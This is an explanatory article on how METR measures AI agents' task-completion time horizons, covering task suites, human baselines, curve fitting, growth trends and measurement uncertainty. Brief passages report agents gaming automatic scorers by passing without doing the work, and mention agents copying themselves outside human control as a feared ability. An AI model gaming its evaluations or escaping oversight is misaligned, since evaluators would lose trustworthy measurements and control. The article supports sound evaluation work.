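# Measuring what AI agents can do at work: time horizons, reliability, human intervention and labour replaced

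## What a measure of task capability is meant to tell us

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. The model, usually a large language model, reads an instruction and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. It then reads the result and picks the next action, and repeats this until it submits its work or reaches a limit. Developers call the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop a scaffold. A test measures the model and the scaffold together, since a good model with poor tools may fail at things it could otherwise do.

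Companies now give AI agents work that they used to give only to people, especially software development. Employers and workers want to know how much of that work agents can take over, as do the governments and AI companies that worry about what a capable agent might do unsupervised. The usual way to find out is a test, with the result most often reported as one number. People infer much more from that number than the test supports.

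### How a test produces a score

Evaluators start with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Much of the best-known work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's main paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the shortest tasks, the agent answers a single question, such as which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One mid-sized task, which takes a person nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the longest, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with a thirtyfold improvement as the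 goal.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the organisation updates its results, describes how it runs an evaluation. Staff first try the model on a few practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times independently on each task in the real test. In each run, the agent works alone until it finishes or exhausts its time or its token budget, the amount of text it may process and write. Reviewers then check suspicious runs, because an agent sometimes satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, and check whether the token budget was large enough to give the model a fair chance.

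A program scores each attempt. Some tasks have a right answer, and others are scored on a scale. Kwa and colleagues converted the scaled scores to pass or fail by setting a threshold at human level. For the eight-hour machine learning problems, for instance, the threshold was the average score of people who had worked on them for seven to nine hours. The agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that pass.

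Automatic scoring excludes work whose quality no program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, partly avoids this limit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes a task in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. An agent's success rate therefore depends on how many such tasks the evaluators include, even though the agent stays the same.

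A claim such as "the agent succeeds at 60% of tasks" is incomplete without saying which tasks were used and why they were chosen. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives two scores from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 90.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the best model at the release of Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test that also spans many subjects, got 13.4% on it. The newer questions are harder, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the test's makers also removed questions that the best models of the time could answer, so the low score partly reflects how the questions were selected. METR also selects tasks by what models can do, though less strictly. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years. The result also depends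 on how the tasks are averaged. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the largest families would not dominate.

### Difficulty in human working time

Human working time offers a common scale for tasks from different suites. Evaluators measure how long a qualified person needs for each task, which is called the task's human baseline, and treat longer tasks as harder. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years of experience on average. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, they used researchers' estimates. The professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could.

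Measuring each task by how long it takes a person lets us compare very different agents on one chart. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take a person around 110 minutes. These lengths are the agents' time horizons, which METR obtains by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures across tasks of different lengths.

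A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. When an agent succeeds at the task, it is typically several times faster. Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is one long task when each repair exposes the next fault, because the work cannot be split up that way. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that amount to several weeks of full-time work.

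People began describing AI ability in terms of human time when trying to forecast AI progress, before METR's tests. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives examples of what matching the brain would involve, each with a time limit, such as writing code that solves a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The limits made the tasks definite, but Carlsmith did not use them to rank AI systems.

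In a draft report on AI timelines (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of the most important quantities in the report was the "effective horizon length", which Cotra explained in an interview with Filan (2021) as the time a model must act before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that plays StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes until the game ends. The longer the wait, the more computation each piece of feedback takes, so Cotra used the horizon to estimate training costs and did not define it at a particular success rate.

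*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) came closest to the present measure. It defines a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has only time t to do a task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at writing large software applications or founding a startup.

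Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks in one suite, mostly software tasks, whereas a two-hour AGI would outperform most experts at most kinds of thinking. Ngo deliberately ignored how much computation the AI uses, reasoning that the bottleneck is usually whether it can do the task at all. That simplification is sensible for a forecaster, but an employer has to consider what the computation costs.

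One reader of Ngo's post objected that the kind of task matters more than how long it takes a person. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might take equally long, yet the objector expected language models to manage the summary soon and the invention never. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, and claimed only that the dates would be closer together than one would otherwise expect. The data give this weaker claim fair support. Across the task suite of Kwa and colleagues, models' average success rate drops as human time rises, and the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation. But the relation is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute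 and thirty-minute tasks. Human time is a reasonable proxy for difficulty over a wide range of task lengths, but a poor one for comparing two particular tasks.

### Four questions behind one score

Suppose a firm needs a script to copy its customer records from an old database into a new one. A competent programmer takes two hours to write it. An agent given the same instructions produces a working script half the time. Before using the agent, the firm would want to know whether it can do the task at all, how reliably it does it, how much human help it needs, and whether using it costs less than paying the programmer. A single score tends to mix together the answers to these four questions.

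An agent that succeeds half the time can do the task, at least for this script and this scaffold. For some purposes, little else matters. Kwa and colleagues were partly concerned with dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself outside human control, and anyone who fears this has reason to worry about an agent that manages it in half its attempts. The firm's position is different because it has to deal with the failures.

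The figure leaves it unclear how dependable the agent is. The agent might have an even chance on every script of this kind, or it might always succeed with tidy records and always fail when some fields are empty. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depends on how tidy the records are, the firm can learn which databases to give the agent and which to keep for the programmer. Sorting them won't help if success is a matter of chance, though a second attempt may well work. A 50% success rate may also be far too low. METR says that some tasks, those where failure is serious and mistakes are hard to detect, need a success rate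 of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

The score gives even less information about human help, because nobody helps the agent during METR's runs. A script that mishandles one date format counts as a failure, and so does one that scrambles every record, although the programmer could fix the first in a minute and would throw the second away. A higher score also may not mean a proportional drop in the help needed. According to METR's note, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

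Whether the agent is cheaper than the programmer depends on things the test does not measure: the price of running the agent, the programmer's pay, and the time the programmer spends writing instructions, waiting and checking. The programmer has to check every script, since nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. An agent that fails half the time could still be a bargain if a glance at the new database is enough to expose a bad copy, but with the same success rate it is a nuisance if the programmer must compare the records by hand for most of an afternoon.

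### Assisting a worker, automating a task, replacing a job

The firm can also use the agent in ways that mean very different things for the programmer.

If the agent assists, the programmer still writes the script, perhaps faster. Researchers call this change in a person's speed or output "uplift". A success rate is a weak guide to uplift, because the programmer may keep useful code from a failed attempt or spend a long time reading a successful one. METR's February progress report (2026) noted that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes uplift harder to measure from the time each task takes.

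To automate the task, the firm has the agent write the whole script and uses it in place of the programmer's. The programmer still has a job and spends the two hours on something else. Test suites come closest to measuring this kind of automation because they are also used to check a finished product.

Replacing the job is a much larger step, because the agent must take over everything the firm employs the programmer to do. Somebody had to notice that the old database needed replacing, agree with the sales department on which records to keep, and answer for the ones that went missing. Lee observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, that goals shift as people work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. For similar reasons, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because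 most jobs involve dealing with other people and no algorithm can score their success. An agent could therefore write every two-hour script in the firm without replacing the programmer's job. Conversely, if assistance makes a team of programmers fast enough, the firm may decide that it needs fewer of them, even though the agent has not taken over any one person's entire job.

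## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates an agent's time horizon from how long each task in its suite takes a person and how often the agent passes it. It fits a curve to those numbers and finds the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues described this method in 2025. The calculation has changed very little since then, although METR has changed the tasks a good deal.

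### Timing people on the tasks

The 170 original tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven hard problems in machine learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, the Software Atomic Actions, are single steps in a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2, which has a horizon of two seconds, would have failed nearly every task in the other two collections, and METR could not have used those failures alone to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

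Kwa and colleagues describe roughly what tasks of each length involve. Tasks of under a minute test things a software engineer would know. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. A task has to take about an hour to stand alone as a project with some economic value, and the eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects.

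METR's professionals made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286 of them, about half. On the one-step tasks they succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time, so a programmer who gives up after six hours has no effect on it. The human time is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale that runs in doublings, since two hours is twice the faster time and half the slower one.

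METR uses an expert's estimate of how long a task takes people if nobody attempted it or too few succeeded. According to Fithian, this applied to 29% of the tasks in the version of the suite METR used in early 2026.

### From passes and failures to a curve

The agent then attempts the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave it about eight runs at each task, while METR now gives six. When an HCAST task is scored on a scale, both people and agents pass by reaching the target score that METR gave the human professionals.

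METR now has a human time for each task and the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits a logistic curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time and p is the predicted chance that the agent passes. The function σ converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100%, and large negative numbers come close to 0%. The other two quantities, h and β, come from a separate fit for each agent.

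When a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a high β passes nearly all tasks a little shorter than its horizon and almost none a little longer, while an agent with a low β has a mix of passes and failures over a wide range of lengths. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio between task lengths matters, so going from one hour to two reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

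Suppose an agent has h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2 so that they count doublings. A two-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, since log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying by β gives 1.2, so the predicted success rate is σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, which gives −1.2 and a predicted success rate of about 23%.

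| Human time for the task | Doublings short of the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 86% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |

If β were 1.2, the agent would still have an eight-hour horizon, but it would pass about 92% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 8% at 32-hour ones. An employer with many two-hour tasks would care a great deal about that difference but could not tell from the horizon alone.

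The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). This formula uses natural logarithms, which change the example's β from 0.6 to about 0.87. The example agent's 80% horizon is then about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

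A computer finds h and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. If the agent passed a two-hour task in six runs out of eight, a curve that predicts a 77% success rate for that task fits the result much better than one that predicts 20%. Each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts for as much as four unrelated tasks. METR's program used to penalise steep curves, which METR later called a mistake. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

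Finally, METR estimates how much h might have differed if it had picked other tasks. It uses a bootstrap, a method that creates simulated test results by resampling the real ones. A program picks task families at random, with repeats allowed, then picks tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. This margin can be very wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

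### The link to school exams

Kwa and colleagues were inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to work out a person's ability and a question's difficulty from a set of answers. In the theory's simplest version, the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty.

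Examiners usually infer a question's difficulty from the answers, so a question that few people get right counts as hard. METR instead sets a task's difficulty in advance, from the time humans take to do it, and uses the agent's results only to estimate h and β. It can therefore add a new agent without changing the horizons of the old ones. METR's formula also gives each agent its own slope, whereas examiners who let slopes vary usually assign them to the questions.

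METR measures ability in hours, a unit that people understand, whereas an ability score from an exam has no natural unit. Fithian regards this choice of unit as the key idea of the method and compares it to the Lexile Framework, which gives reading ability an external scale. The research organisation Epoch AI made the opposite choice for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also builds on item response theory, but its points do not correspond to anything outside the tests. Epoch can therefore combine many benchmarks, including ones for which nobody has timed a person, but the resulting score is harder to interpret.

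Both approaches assume that one number can sum up an agent's ability. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that supports this assumption. Models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between any two models' results. METR's method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds well across the suite's full range of task lengths, but poorly among tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes.

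### Neither running time nor time unsupervised

The hours in the formula are hours of human work, and the time the agent takes does not enter the calculation. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work for eight hours or that its owner can leave it alone for that long, although people often read it that way.

Agents are usually faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR says this is because they take fewer actions and have less to look up. For example, they often write a program in one go, where a person would write and revise it. METR does not publish agents' exact running times, because these vary greatly with the set-up and the company that hosts the model.

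An agent can also run for a long time and have a short horizon. A program that sorts incoming email might run for a year and never do a task that would take a person more than a few seconds.

The second reading, that an owner can leave the agent alone for eight hours, is the more dangerous one. The horizon does describe unsupervised work, but it is the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and a failed run may go wrong in its first minute. The mistake is worse when the agent works faster than a person. If the agent in the example is five times as fast, in eight hours it could get through a job that takes a person 40 hours, but if that job is a single connected task, the curve predicts only about a 20% chance of success. The risk of leaving the agent alone also depends on what it could damage in the meantime, which METR's formula leaves out.

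### The trend up to 2025

Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and plotted them against release date. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time. They estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days.

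As Fithian points out, the release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not the method. METR also tried fitting a straight line to the horizons themselves and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted much worse than the exponential. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

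Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend line, which gives the doubling time, more than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and reached the same view, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation while single horizons changed more.

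The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures. o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not fully comparable, because o1 passed more tasks and the ones it failed were harder.

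There were already signs of a faster pace. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was clearly above the long-run trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues were wary of this figure because the human times were estimates by engineers, who seem to have underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerate the growth that followed.

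The paper extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. New employees start to become useful after about that long, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does. One month is about six and a half doublings from o3's horizon of 110 minutes. The central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or 2027 or even late 2026 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

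### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained an error or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

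METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, though the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5's, then the longest, rose by 11% to five hours and 20 minutes. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell, one of them from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained little of the difference.

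The line became steeper because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, because METR had no new results for the oldest models and reused its earlier results. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, as it had no strict rule for choosing them. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from METR's choice of tasks.

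The larger suite also soon had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting its program in March, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Finding where a curve crosses 50% requires plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, and METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

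### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update, which focuses on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original suite, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not mention a success rate, but METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate.

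Both press accounts also attribute a doubling time of about four months to METR's original chart. The 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months is close to what METR found in January 2026 for models released since 2023. The difference is large when expressed as growth per year:

| Source of the estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | about 3.4 times |
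| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | recent leading models | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The newest figure falls between the two from January, so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up during 2026, but it does show that the fast pace has continued for longer tasks. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes about 1.7 doublings, which would take a year at the old rate of one doubling every seven months and a little over six months at the new rate.

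The human times behind these results are less reliable than those of 2025. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. Timing several professionals on a week-long task is slow and expensive, and some of them will fail. A horizon of "about a working week" therefore refers to tasks that someone judged would take a week, and a consistent error in judging the longest tasks would distort both the horizon and its growth.

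Even so, progress has been faster than an informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. A horizon of a working week would be close to the top of Cotra's range, though METR measured it on different tasks from the ones Cotra had in mind.

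## How much the horizon depends on the method

In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or about two and a half working days. One of the method's main authors wrote in METR's January note that the true figure might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, with no way to tell which.

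For most earlier models, the interval ran from about half the estimate to about double it. It widened as models began to pass nearly every task in METR's suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6.5 |

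The Opus 4.5 figures come from the original 170 tasks, and the other two rows from the enlarged suite of 228.

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Any upper limit on its horizon therefore depends largely on its failures at the 15 tasks it didn't solve reliably. METR computes the confidence interval by resampling the tasks. When a resample leaves out most of those 15, few failures remain to pull the success curve below 50%, and the estimated horizon rises sharply.

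Mythos Preview's interval has a smaller ratio of upper to lower end, but METR did not measure the model's horizon any better. Resampling shows how much the result depends on which of the existing tasks METR chose. It cannot show how the model would do at 40-hour tasks because the suite has none, so METR gave only a lower bound.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* contains an extreme example from a different suite, in which the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Because Astra did very well on ten of the shorter benchmarks and the suite had few long tasks, the data barely constrained the fitted curve for long tasks. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks between 2 and 96 hours long, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

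Comparisons between two models are more precise than the estimate of either model's horizon. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so an unusually easy sample of tasks raises both horizons and leaves the ratio between them much the same. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite in January 2026, most of the new values fell inside the old intervals.

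### Why the growth rate is better known

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in 2026. That is a 21,600-fold increase, or 14.4 doublings in about seven years, one every 5.8 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is only six hours, there were 13.4 doublings, one every 6.3 months. If it is 24 hours, the doubling time is 5.5 months. A twofold error in Opus 4.6's horizon therefore changes the estimated growth rate by only about 7%.

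Forecasts based on the trend are similarly insensitive to errors in the horizons. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, models would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than forecast. That is about two years at the original pace of seven months per doubling, or one year at the 3.6 months that Faisal reports for recent models.

Over short periods the growth rate is much less certain. Suppose horizons double three times in a year, or once every four months. If the last horizon estimate is off by a factor of two, the real number of doublings is two or four, so the doubling time is six months or three months. The newest models also have the widest confidence intervals, and METR has timed very few people on the longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if METR consistently misjudges how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged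 how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may also have been stronger programmers. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. This would make recent models' horizons too short, and the real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

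Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped growth trends to the January 2026 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The growth rate also depends on how one defines the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human professionals, rather than the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. By this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Some of this difference arises because model and human success rates both fall as tasks get longer, and when the two curves cross at a shallow angle, a small rise in either one moves the crossing a long way. The definition also relies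 on the human failure rate, which METR distrusts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

### Which tasks and runs count

METR thinks the choice of tasks affects the measured horizon more than any choice in the analysis. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few tasks of one type can dominate the results for a range of lengths.

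In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR tested the effect of removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Excluding them is a reasonable precaution, since a model might have seen their solutions in training. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these problems, and from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR believes the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems and RE-Bench consists of them. Leaving these problems out would have been equally defensible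 and would have made the horizon almost five hours shorter.

METR also has to decide how to score runs in which the agent games the scorer, for instance by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers then settle the scores. Suppose an agent passes a 12-hour task in four of six runs, but gamed the scorer in three of those four. Its success rate on that task is 67% if the gamed runs count as passes, 17% if they count as failures, and 33% if the evaluators discard them. Four RE-Bench problems moved Opus 4.6's horizon by hours, so the scoring of gamed runs on a few long tasks could do the same.

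### How long the tasks take people

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although these times contain substantial error. From tasks that several people completed, METR calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true time. Experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the times people later achieved in 80% of cases.

Random errors of this size do not simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. If a model passes a supposed 20-hour task that really takes ten hours, its horizon comes out too long. This effect is largest for models with horizons near the upper end of the suite, because their horizons depend on the longest tasks.

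METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The second correction, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), estimates what the horizon would be if the data had no errors. METR added increasing amounts of random error to the data, with 200 simulated datasets for each amount, and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extended that trend backwards to zero error, which reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, depending on the details. METR warns against relying on these figures and says it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for leading models.

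Failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, have the opposite effect, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. Medical researchers have the same kind of partial information about patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. That correction is probably too large if, as METR says, many people failed for irrelevant reasons, but ignoring every failure probably makes the horizons too short.

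The choice of average matters almost as much. Using the arithmetic mean of the times from successful attempts, instead of the geometric mean, would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer on average. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs. An employer who pays by the hour might prefer the arithmetic mean, because one very slow programmer adds a lot to the bill.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty about human times through the rest of the calculation, including for tasks with only a few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. This widened the intervals for models' horizons by 14%, a modest change given how wide they already were. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's professionals, as a group, were faster or slower than they should be by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a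 factor of 2.3, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours would become about 5 or about 28. The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations.

### The shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but strong models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success greatly worsens the fit, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give such failures a higher probability. This shortens the 80% horizon and, for the most capable models, lengthens the 50% horizon.

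METR showed that better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's headline score, the 50% horizon. It altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR fitted 11 alternatives to its usual curve. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, while others, such as a rolling average, assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was twice the lowest. Most of the alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many lengthened the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The results of reasonable choices generally stayed within METR's published intervals.

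METR tested which curve predicts best by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each one. That would make horizons at higher success rates less reliable, because they depend on the slope. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. METR thinks a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

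Fithian's reanalysis from October 2026 tests a more basic assumption, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It replaces the logarithm with a flexible function of it:

p = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

Here p, t and σ mean the same as in METR's formula, α is the agent's ability, and β is the slope, which all agents share. The function f is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that can bend but never turn downwards. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's formula with a shared slope.

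Fithian fitted this formula and a more elaborate version that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. To test them, Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. The correction matters most for six systems, largely from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which account for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a curve of the wrong shape. For the strongest systems, the straight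 line and the spline give almost the same horizon.

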